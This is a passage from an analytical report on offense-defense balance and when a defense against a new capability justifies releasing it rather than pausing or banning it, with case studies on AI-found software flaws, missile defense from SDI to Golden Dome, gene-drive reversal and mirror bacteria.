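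The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Even on a generous count, maintainers had fixed only about 9% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If both sides find 900 flaws and defenders fix 9% of theirs, attackers can still use about 827, compared with 90 if defenders fix all of theirs. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that the pattern favors defenders in the end only if they keep spending. An organization that spends almost nothing on security becomes easier to attack as tools improve.

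Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave out the new flaws that developers keep adding, and they assume that attackers and defenders have no tendency to find the same flaws. They show that such a tendency would help defenders. If similar AI systems do find similar flaws, as Silvanovich expects, the dangerous early phase could be milder than the table suggests.

Missile defense behaves differently, because defenders must increase their effort faster than the attacker to keep the damage from growing. Suppose defenders fire one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets past hits. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, one hits on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 10 hit. To hold the average at one hit against 100 missiles, defenders would need two interceptors for each missile, or 200 in all, which is 20 times as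 many as they first used. Defenders could avoid this only by filling the sky with so many interceptors that no path to the target remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

A defense should therefore be judged by whether enough of it can close every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that closing a route must stop an attack there, and that an attack that fails on every route must fail altogether. They leave pathogens to later research, but the same conditions are useful for judging defenses against them. Vaccines alone will leave routes open however much governments spend, because each vaccine covers so few pathogens. Air filters and respirators come closer to closing every route, at least for airborne diseases.

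A threshold also helps defenders against infectious disease. If each infected person would infect R others, an outbreak shrinks when more than 1 − 1/R of those infections are prevented. That threshold is half when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5. General protection already in place could therefore stop an outbreak without protecting everyone perfectly.

### Where cybersecurity is now

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders in the long run. This resembles the curve in the table, but the reasons are different. Attackers can find a flaw and build an exploit in a few quick steps, while defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and avoid breaking anything. Over time, defenders could benefit from seeing all of their own systems and repairing them continuously, which an outsider would find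 hard to match.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. When the scoring required defenders to keep their services running, the difference between their success rate and the attackers' rate of breaking in was not statistically significant, a result the paper calls near-parity. A contest can fail to detect a difference that exists, though. The result is a good reason to doubt that attackers always win between equally equipped AI systems, but it does not cover the delays that cause much of the trouble outside a contest, such as waiting for a hospital manager to approve a restart.

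### Whether a fix exists, works and spreads

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw often makes people safer because it leads to a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when that argument applies outside software. Most of their questions about publishing research apply equally to releasing a capability.

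Publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. It gives little to experts who would have made the discovery anyway, or to people who can't use it. So even if a developer is right that foreign governments already have a capability, releasing it may still give it to thousands of criminals.

Defenders gain more when a fix exists, works well and spreads easily. Software usually meets all three conditions. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Organizations often take more than a month to install patches, so Shevlane and Dafoe were probably too optimistic about installation, but defenders in most other fields are much worse off.

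For some diseases there may be no fix to publish. Researchers have tried for decades to make a vaccine against HIV without success. In other cases a fix works but few people adopt it. A researcher showed in 2003 that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Offensive knowledge may also be useless for defense. In nuclear engineering, for example, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter.

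Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be hard to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone and obtain money. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no company can change with a software update.

Detection may help, but publishing a defense can weaken it, because attackers can learn from it too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested this with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. After a detector filtered out the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

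Coverage is roughly the chance that a fix exists, times the share of harm it stops where people use it, times the share of potential harm that falls on people who use it. The numbers below are invented.

| Danger | Chance of a fix | Harm it stops | Reach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| New virus from a known family | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Weakness in physical locks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

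Because the factors multiply, one low factor makes the total low. The table also suggests what to work on during a pause. A better remedy for the locks would not help, because the existing one is already perfect, but hardly anyone installs it. For the virus, raising the vaccine's reach from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise coverage from 0.38 to 0.58.

The virus's 0.38 is an average over two outcomes, an 80% chance of a vaccine that gives coverage of 0.48 and a 20% chance of no vaccine. A government planning for the worst case should consider the second outcome separately.

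Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases. They do not count the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the damage.

### The price of one more unit of defense

A well-known test of whether a defense will last comes from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, his adviser Paul Nitze said that any such system would have to meet three conditions. It had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) summarizes them. The third condition meant that adding defense had to be so cheap that the other side would have "no incentive to add additional offensive capability" to overcome it (Nitze, quoted in Costlow, 2022, *A Curious Criterion*).

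The words "at the margin" matter because an average can mislead. Suppose a defender's first $1 million cancels $5 million of attack spending, but the next $1 million cancels only $500,000. Each dollar of defense has canceled $2.75 of attack spending on average, but if the attacker spends another $1 million, the defender would have to spend $2 million more to cancel it. Canceling the attacker's next million might cost even more.

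Defenses that people can copy freely tend to do well on this test. In DARPA's competition, each patched flaw cost about $6,600, compared with a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's test network. At those prices, a patch would pay for itself after stopping 40 attacks, and a single patch can protect thousands of organizations, although each has its own installation costs. Respirators and vaccine doses protect one person each, so the cost of these defenses rises with the population.

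Costlow, who used to work on missile defense policy at the Pentagon, thinks Nitze's test has had far too much influence. The test assumes that an opponent knows what each side's weapons cost, has the money to build more and wants to spend it that way. The United States doesn't apply this test to other weapons. It paid about $13 billion for the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which an enemy could presumably sink with something much cheaper. If interceptors saved American cities from ten North Korean warheads, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads.

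He is right that a defense can fail Nitze's test and still be well worth buying. But someone deciding about a release needs to know whether coverage will hold once attackers respond. If it costs $3 to cancel $1 of attack, a country can easily afford the $30 million needed to stop criminals who spend $10 million. It may not be able to afford $30 billion against a rival state that spends $10 billion. The test is therefore most useful when applied separately to each kind of attacker, taking both price and budget into account.

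The prices are often very uncertain. Lohn (2025), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million. By choosing an estimate from that range, a defender can make almost any defense appear to pass or fail.

### Many attempts

Experts often say that defenders must succeed every time while attackers need to succeed only once. Both the National Academies and CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describe cybersecurity this way. How much this asymmetry matters depends on the number of attempts and on how much harm one successful attack can do.

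If a defense stops each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − qⁿ

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A defense that stops 99% of attempts has an 18% chance of letting at least one through over 20 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, it would have to stop about 99.95% of attempts.

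Whether this ruins the defense depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose every attempt would succeed without the defense. If each success does the same amount of damage, as when criminals rob one company after another, a defense that stops 99% of attempts prevents 99% of the harm, so its coverage is 0.99 however many attempts there are. If the first success does all the damage, as when one release starts a pandemic, the same defense has coverage of 0.82 against 20 attempts, and one that stops 90% of attempts has coverage of only 0.12. In the decision model, release needed coverage above 0.8 to beat a ban and above 0.88 to beat a pause, so 20 attempts could leave even a 99% defense short of the level needed to beat a pause.

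Attackers face a similar problem when a defense has several layers. Lohn lists nine common arguments that cyberspace favors attackers, including that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and nine that it favors defenders, including that an attacker must get past every defense. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99.9%, which reduces the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds to about 2%.

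Real layers and attempts are seldom independent. One stolen administrator's password may open all three layers at once. Similarly, a defense might have a 1% chance of containing a hidden weakness that lets all 20 attempts through, and otherwise stop every one. The average number of successes is the same as if each attempt had its own 1% chance, so independence matters little for robberies, where the losses add up. But one success may be enough to start a pandemic, so a defense that fails rarely and completely would be much better there than one that fails at random on one attempt in a hundred.

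### Larger harms

Coverage removes a percentage of the harm, so a large enough increase in the possible harm can cancel its benefit. If a capability could do 100 times as much harm as the one it replaces, coverage of 0.99 leaves the same expected loss as the older capability caused with no defense at all. More generally, when possible harm grows by a factor of k, coverage has to reach

1 − 1/k

just to keep the loss where it was. For a tenfold increase that is 0.9, and for a thousandfold increase it is 0.999.

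It is hard to show that a defense is this good. If testers try 300 independent attacks and the defense stops all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it stops at least 99% of such attacks. The same confidence in 99.9% requires about 3,000 attacks without a failure, and these would have to resemble what real attackers will do. Testers can simulate thousands of attacks on a computer network, but they can't run thousands of trial pandemics, so a claim of 99.9% coverage in biology would rest largely on models and guesswork.

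### Discoveries with no defense

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if there were no adequate defense against some discovery. Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organizations can produce. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if very few people in that world wanted to destroy a city, there would be enough of them to destroy a great many cities.

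His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing, global governance, or both become much stronger. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, governments cannot reliably solve the most serious international problems or stop small groups from breaking the law, and some people would accept great harm to themselves to cause destruction.

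A less destructive weapon can be as dangerous as a more destructive one if it is easier to make. If five fairly skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, because the damage would build up one bomb at a time. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from one release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one attack would have to succeed.

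A vulnerability is permanent unless people develop an affordable defense or lose the ability to cause the harm. Bostrom supports developing protective technology first, but he accepts that this will not solve cases in which "destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity". In those cases, a pause meant to last until defenses are ready would have no natural end.

That strengthens the case for a ban, but it may also make a ban very hard to enforce. In Bostrom's story, if a government closed its physics departments, everyone would wonder why, some physicists would work out the secret, and researchers abroad would rediscover it. He thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that would be over 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss over 80. To catch more of them,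 Bostrom considers having everyone wear a device that sends video and sound to AI monitors, which might cost $140 per person per year. The objections to such a system are obviously serious, but he mostly leaves them for others to discuss.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

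Bostrom's hypothesis undermines the assumption that a defense will eventually appear because one always has. Even if he is right, though, the hypothesis can't show which capabilities are dangerous. A developer who wants to release a capability on the assumption that a defense will appear should be able to describe that defense.

### Has technology ever upset the balance?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that there is little historical evidence of large changes in the balance, even during technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper with no visible increase in biological attacks. The share of the world's people killed in war each year showed almost no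 long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although weapons changed from swords to aircraft and tanks.

Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that helps attackers therefore exposes them to attack as well.

Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that war deaths do not measure the balance, because strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage can also be enough to destroy a society, even if the balance later recovers. Cullen adds that the deadliest wars have become worse since 1600. One reader answered that this may only mean that more countries now fight at the same time, since the English Civil War killed about 4.5%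 of the population but had little effect on the world total.

Readers of Tabarrok's essay raised other problems. In encryption, the balance has clearly shifted a long way toward defense. A single expert once had a chance of breaking a government's code, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break. People also avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them, so losses can stay low even when attackers have a large advantage. And only a civilization that has not collapsed can compile the statistics.

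Tabarrok's evidence is still useful against the claim that every powerful new technology leads to disaster. It is a much weaker reason to release a particular capability, because stability may have been expensive. By his own figures, US military spending on cybersecurity grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold overall. A graph covering six centuries is also too coarse to show what happens in the months between an attack becoming possible and the defense arriving, which is the period a pause is meant to cover. Cheap genome sequencing is too recent for its record to reveal much about rare attacks.

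### Why one balance is not enough

Much of this disagreement comes from speaking about "the" balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because each balance depends on who is fighting and what they want. Lohn goes further and doubts that defining a single balance for cyberspace is feasible or even desirable. He thinks it more useful to ask how AI will shift each part of it.

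In ISSF's *AR83 Response*, the security scholar Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance between cyber attack and defense differs for each pair of opponents, depending on how skillfully each one manages complicated technology and how complicated its goals are. For example, stealing a poorly protected company's customer list is far easier than secretly damaging the machinery in a nuclear plant. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

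Policy can also change the balance between attack and defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of quality standards for AI tools. Without them, hospitals and power companies hesitate to adopt AI defenses, while attackers don't need an assurance of quality before using AI.

Anyone judging a release should therefore estimate coverage separately for each important combination of attacker, target and harm. An average could look reassuring even if there were almost no defense against one combination, such as a terrorist group spreading a contagious disease.

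### Five tests

These tests check for conditions in which an estimate based on typical attacks is likely to be too high. An AI system that finds software flaws raises some of the five concerns because worms spread by themselves and many organizations patch late, though most single attacks do limited damage. A method for making viruses more dangerous could raise all of them.

- *Does the harm spread by itself?* If so, find out how quickly it doubles and what could slow it before the main defense is ready.
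- *Is one success enough?* If so, estimate the number of attempts and use the chance that any of them gets through. The share of attempts stopped will be far too reassuring.
- *Do defenders have to protect everyone?* If so, look at coverage among the worst-protected people and organizations, since attackers can choose them.
- *Can attacks take forms that nobody has prepared for?* If so, give little weight to defenses designed for known attacks and more to general ones, such as air filters or limits on what each computer account can do.
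- *Is the harm beyond repair?* If so, leave compensation and recovery out of the estimate and count only the harm that defenses prevent.

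## Gene drives, nuclear missiles and mirror bacteria

A *gene drive* is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, instead of the usual half. Biologists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. A *suppression drive* would shrink the mosquito population, while a *replacement drive* would leave the insects alive but unable to pass on the parasite. Either kind could cross borders, and nobody could recapture all the insects, so biologists began asking whether a second release could undo the first years before anyone was ready to try a drive in the wild.

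### Overwriting a gene drive

Any such remedy has to arrive quickly. Suppose that a drive makes up 0.1% of the copies of a gene in a population, does its carriers no harm and always copies itself successfully. After n generations its share is

1 − 0.999^(2^n)

The gene drive has spread to only 6% of the population after six generations, but to 64% after 10 and 98% after 12. If a generation takes a month, few people would have noticed the drive after half a year, but it would have changed almost the whole population by the end of the year.

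Esvelt and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, proposed a *reversal drive* that would spread in the same way as an earlier drive and overwrite its changes. It could be used if the earlier drive had unexpected side effects or if someone had released it without public consent. If necessary, a third drive could restore the original gene, but the animals would still carry some of the editing machinery, including the gene for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA.

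DiCarlo and colleagues tested the idea in yeast in 2015. According to *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*, a 2022 review, the second drive replaced the first with more than 99% efficiency and restored the gene that the first had disrupted. But the yeast still carried a drive. As the review points out, people who wanted the first one removed might object to the second for the same reasons.

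Wild animals are also harder to reach than yeast in a laboratory. *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella, Gunning and colleagues, 2017) modeled and compared three countermeasures released eight generations after a suppression drive, when the drive made up just over 20% of the gene copies.

| Countermeasure | What it does | Long-run result in the model |
|---|---|---|
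| Resistant gene | Gives animals a version of the gene that the drive cannot change | The drive becomes rare but persists |
| Reversal drive | Overwrites the first drive only | The first drive, the reversal drive and the original gene all persist |
| Immunizing reversal drive | Overwrites both the first drive and the original gene | The first drive disappears, and so does the original gene |

The reversal drive doesn't eliminate the first drive because the two drives and the original gene keep displacing one another, as in rock, paper, scissors. The first drive converts the original gene, and the reversal drive converts the first drive. But the reversal drive slightly harms its carriers, so animals with the original gene gradually outbreed them, and the first drive then has more copies of the original gene to convert. With the levels of harm that Vella and colleagues assumed, their equations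 settle at about 6% for the first drive and 47% each for the reversal drive and the original gene.

Although that result falls short of a recall, it would prevent much of the harm. Without a countermeasure, the suppression drive in this example would wipe out the population. With the reversal drive, about 6% of the animals in each generation would die before breeding, mostly because the reversal drive itself harms them. A replacement drive with an unwanted effect would be more troublesome, since roughly one animal in nine would still carry it.

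Releasing more of the countermeasure does not always help. In a model by Vella and colleagues, adding one animal with the reversal drive for every animal already in the population left the first drive at a fairly constant level. When they added only one for every ten, the first drive spread further at first but then fell almost to zero, where chance could eliminate it. A regulator would have to choose whether to accept more damage now for a better chance of getting rid of the drive later. The model assumes that animals mate at random, so it is not enough to decide this for a real mosquito population scattered across villages.

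The immunizing version would remove the first drive more reliably, but it would also change animals that the first drive had never reached. It would leave Cas9 throughout the population, and Vella and colleagues consider the effects of this unclear. If some animals developed natural resistance, this second drive would eventually die out too.

Another approach is to block the drive without editing the animals' genes again. In *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* (2021), Taxiarchi and colleagues tested mosquitoes that produce a protein that inhibits the drive. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, a 2022 review, reports that caged populations with only the drive crashed after six generations, as expected. In cages that also had the inhibitor, the drive and the inhibitor reached a balance and the population survived. *Anti-CRISPR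 Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inhibitor also worked in larger cages, under conditions closer to those in nature.

These are the best tests so far of a defense against a drive, and they used a mosquito species that people would want to alter. But mosquitoes can't migrate into or out of a cage, and the researchers added the inhibitor without first having to discover that something was wrong. The inhibitor also acts on any drive that uses Cas9, so it could block a useful one as well as a harmful one.

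*Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a 2020 review of the European Food Safety Authority's rules for modified insects, notes that a reversal drive may neither bring back the original gene nor fully repair the ecological effects. For example, correcting the prey's genes would not bring back predators that had already starved because their prey disappeared.

People planning the first field trials do not count on being able to reverse a drive. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (2024) describes several ways to do so as theoretical possibilities for further laboratory work, and suggests that insecticide could be the remedy in early trials. Insecticide might well be enough on a small island, but it would be much less useful against a drive that had spread across a continent.

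In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and environmental groups, narrowly voted down a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy that favors judging each proposal separately. The votes do not bind governments. The case-by-case approach suits gene drives fairly well, because regulators can require a developer to build the reversal first and show that it works in the same species. Reversing a drive is far easier if the reversal is ready when the drive has reached 20% of the population than if it takes another four generations to develop.

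### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

Nuclear missiles had already spread when President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On March 23, 1983, he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The next day, Senator Edward Kennedy dismissed the plan as "Star Wars", which became its common nickname.

The program's goal soon shrank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) reports that its first director, General James Abrahamson, described it as an addition to nuclear deterrence and admitted that it would not stop every missile. Engineers moved from lasers and particle beams to small interceptors that would destroy a missile by crashing into it. The last major design, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put perhaps several thousand of these interceptors into orbit.

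In 1991, with the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush refocused the program on defending against limited attacks. Two years later the Clinton administration canceled Brilliant Pebbles and declared the Star Wars era over. The government's auditors at the GAO calculated in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) that the United States had spent $30.4 billion on missile defense since 1985, and they criticized the executive branch for unrealistic budgets and schedules. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed Congress instead. He believed a first phase could have been working by 1993 if the program had received enough money.

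SDI's supporters also argue that it was worthwhile even though it was never built, because the Soviet leadership feared it. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their long-range ballistic missiles within about ten years. They failed to agree because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Some American strategists were relieved, since they thought giving up the missiles would have been reckless. Still, the episode is a troubling precedent for anyone weighing a defense against a restriction, because the hope of a future defense that was never built helped prevent an agreement that would have removed much of the danger at its source.

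Later systems have done little to support that hope. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that no system has yet proved effective against realistic attacks by intercontinental missiles, and that US capabilities will probably stay low for the next 15 years, even against North Korea. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) puts total US spending on missile defense at more than $500 billion over about seven decades. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego also led the American Physical Society study, so the two works should not count as independent opinions.

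The physicists add that such a defense gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people. If North Korea launched 20 missiles with one warhead each and the defense stopped 18, perhaps two million people would die, though the defense might save 18 million. That is a strong reason to want one once an attack is under way, but the remaining deaths make it hard to regard the spread of nuclear missiles as reversible.

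President Trump revived Reagan's ambition in January 2025 with an executive order calling for defenses against missile attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion over 10 years on the project, now called Golden Dome.

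The two sides are probably pricing different things. The CBO had to invent its own design because the Pentagon has kept its design largely secret. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told lawmakers that outside analysts "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He hopes that lasers and other new technology will make each interception cheaper. Outsiders cannot check whether he is right until the Pentagon publishes a design.

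Most of the CBO's total comes from interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the United States would need 7,800 of them to keep 20 in position, enough for two shots at each of 10 missiles. An interceptor has only three to five minutes to hit a missile while the missile's engines are burning, and satellites at that height are always moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Each interceptor would last about five years, so keeping the system running for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

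This layer alone would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles it could engage at once. If an attacker launched an eleventh and the constellation had to grow in proportion, the defender would need another 780 satellites to stop it. No missile costs close to $74 billion, so the space layer clearly fails Nitze's test of cost at the margin. TWZ argues that far cheaper interceptors on the ground could deal with the same limited threats, although they could not hit a missile during its launch.

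Even the full design would not meet the order's goal. The CBO found that a large Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Smaller attacks could also strain it. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles, and that one rogue Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads.

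In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public account of what Golden Dome will cover. By 2028 the Pentagon plans to connect existing systems to defend against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a smaller nuclear power. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology. SDI took eight years to scale back its goal from stopping a massive attack to stopping a limited one, while Golden Dome made limited attacks its first priority within 20 months.

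Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress approved $24 billion for missile defense in a special bill in 2025, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that a further $18 billion for the program was unlikely to pass. Guetlein has warned that the effort would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. A country that tolerates a danger because it expects a defense in 2035 is relying on that defense being funded for nine more years.

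### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds DNA from right-handed molecules and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which warned against creating mirror bacteria. The group included experts in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and some members had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Most were skeptical of the danger at first. One member, Kevin Esvelt, had proposed reversing gene drives ten years earlier, so the group is very unlikely to have overlooked the possibility of a technical remedy.

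They worry that immune systems, which recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might barely respond to reversed molecules. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the worst outcome, in which a substantial share of plant and animal species suffers.

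Possible countermeasures against mirror bacteria include mirror-image antibiotics, crops bred to resist infection, and mirror-image versions of the viruses that kill bacteria. Some of these might work where people could apply them. But nobody could treat every forest, field and river, and the bacteria would keep evolving as they spread, so the countermeasures could protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

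The viruses come closest to a reversal drive, because they would also multiply and spread without help. According to the longer technical report behind the warning, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, they could reduce the peak number of mirror bacteria, but there is "little realistic prospect" that they would avert the large and irreversible harms. A smaller bacterial population could still repeatedly expose people and wildlife to infection.

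Adamala and colleagues also rejected the idea of making the bacteria safe in advance. A developer could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but they might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could deliberately remove the safeguard. Accidents also happen in sealed laboratories, and even a safe version would show others that mirror bacteria are possible.

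The group asked for restrictions at several points:

- Governments should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, and funders should refuse to pay for it.
- Nobody should produce a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring sales of certain mirror-image components of DNA and RNA, and adopting further laws against creating mirror life.

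The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria wanted other work to continue. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Most research on building ordinary cells from scratch would also remain unrestricted. Scientists could study how immune systems react to mirror molecules and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, as long as they worked openly and built nothing that would make mirror bacteria easier to create.

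The restrictions would stay unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* calls the proposal a moratorium, but it is closer to a ban because it has no end date. A promising new antibiotic would also not be enough to lift the restrictions, since the condition concerns the danger itself.

That is reasonable if the possible harm is as large as the group fears. To reflect its view that the benefits are limited and the harm could be immense, we can cut the benefit in the earlier decision model to 0.1 and raise the harm to 5,000, keeping the 10% chance of danger. With these invented numbers and no defenses, a pause would be better than a permanent ban only if its chance of lapsing were below about 1 in 5,600. Defenses that removed half the harm would raise this limit to 1 in 2,800, but few governments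 could promise a chance that low either.

### Who disagrees about mirror life

Few scientists defend creating mirror bacteria. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who says that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that view. Glass signed the 2024 warning, so he is not a neutral judge of what other scientists think, but the public argument has mostly been about how much other research to restrict.

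The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror life remains a distant prospect and that fear of it should not stop work on mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues also want that work to continue. But better methods for making large mirror molecules would help both drug developers and anyone trying to build a mirror cell. Restricting only the last step towards a mirror cell might come too late, while restricting much earlier work could block valuable medicines.

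There is also reason to doubt the forecast of harm. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, so the forecast rests on experiments with individual mirror molecules and on reasoning about ecosystems. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, finds that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible want research banned or at least heavily restricted. The uncertainty supports their position more than their critics', because banning a harmless organism would do little harm, while allowing a dangerous one might be impossible to undo.

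Mirror life did not yet exist in November 2026, and Glickstein estimated that month in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the signatories believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Scientific institutions in Paris, Manchester and Washington have held meetings on the risks, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one.

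A voluntary consensus may not last for 30 years. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published in July 2026, argues that the United States should work with other scientific powers, especially China, because an accident anywhere could become a global catastrophe. It also advises against secrecy, since the materials and skills are available in many countries and secret research could make rivals suspect each other of building the organism. Governments have the unusual advantage of being able to negotiate before any company or army has a stake in the technology.

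### How the defense reaches the danger

Gene drives look the most reversible of the three dangers because a reversal drive can spread from parent to offspring through the same population as the original. Missile interceptors have to be in the right place within minutes, and antibiotics for mirror bacteria would have to reach every infected animal and plant separately.

| Danger | Best evidence for a defense | Main weakness | What more time could provide |
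|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives | Experiments in yeast and caged mosquitoes | Altered genes and ecological damage may remain | A tested reversal before the first release |
| Nuclear missiles | Interceptions in controlled tests | Attackers can add missiles and decoys more cheaply | Better protection against small attacks |
| Mirror bacteria | None against a living mirror organism | Nobody could treat whole ecosystems | Better evidence of how dangerous they would be |

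A pause on releasing gene drives could end once a developer has shown that a drive can be reversed, first in large cages and then in an isolated field trial. Researchers could finish that work in a foreseeable time, and each trial would let them measure how much of the harm the reversal removes.

Waiting for a missile defense has been far less productive. Seventy years of research have improved interceptors, but attackers have developed decoys and multiple warheads over the same period. If a government had allowed a new weapon to spread in 1983 because it expected a shield by the end of the century, it would still lack that shield today.

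During a ban on mirror bacteria, the useful research is on the threat they pose. Experiments on mirror molecules could show that immune systems respond better than Adamala and colleagues expect, which would be a reason to reconsider the ban. Research on detection and treatment is also worth paying for in case someone breaks the ban, because it might save some people and crops, but it would not make a deliberate release any safer for the forests and rivers that nobody could treat.

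## Choosing and writing the restriction

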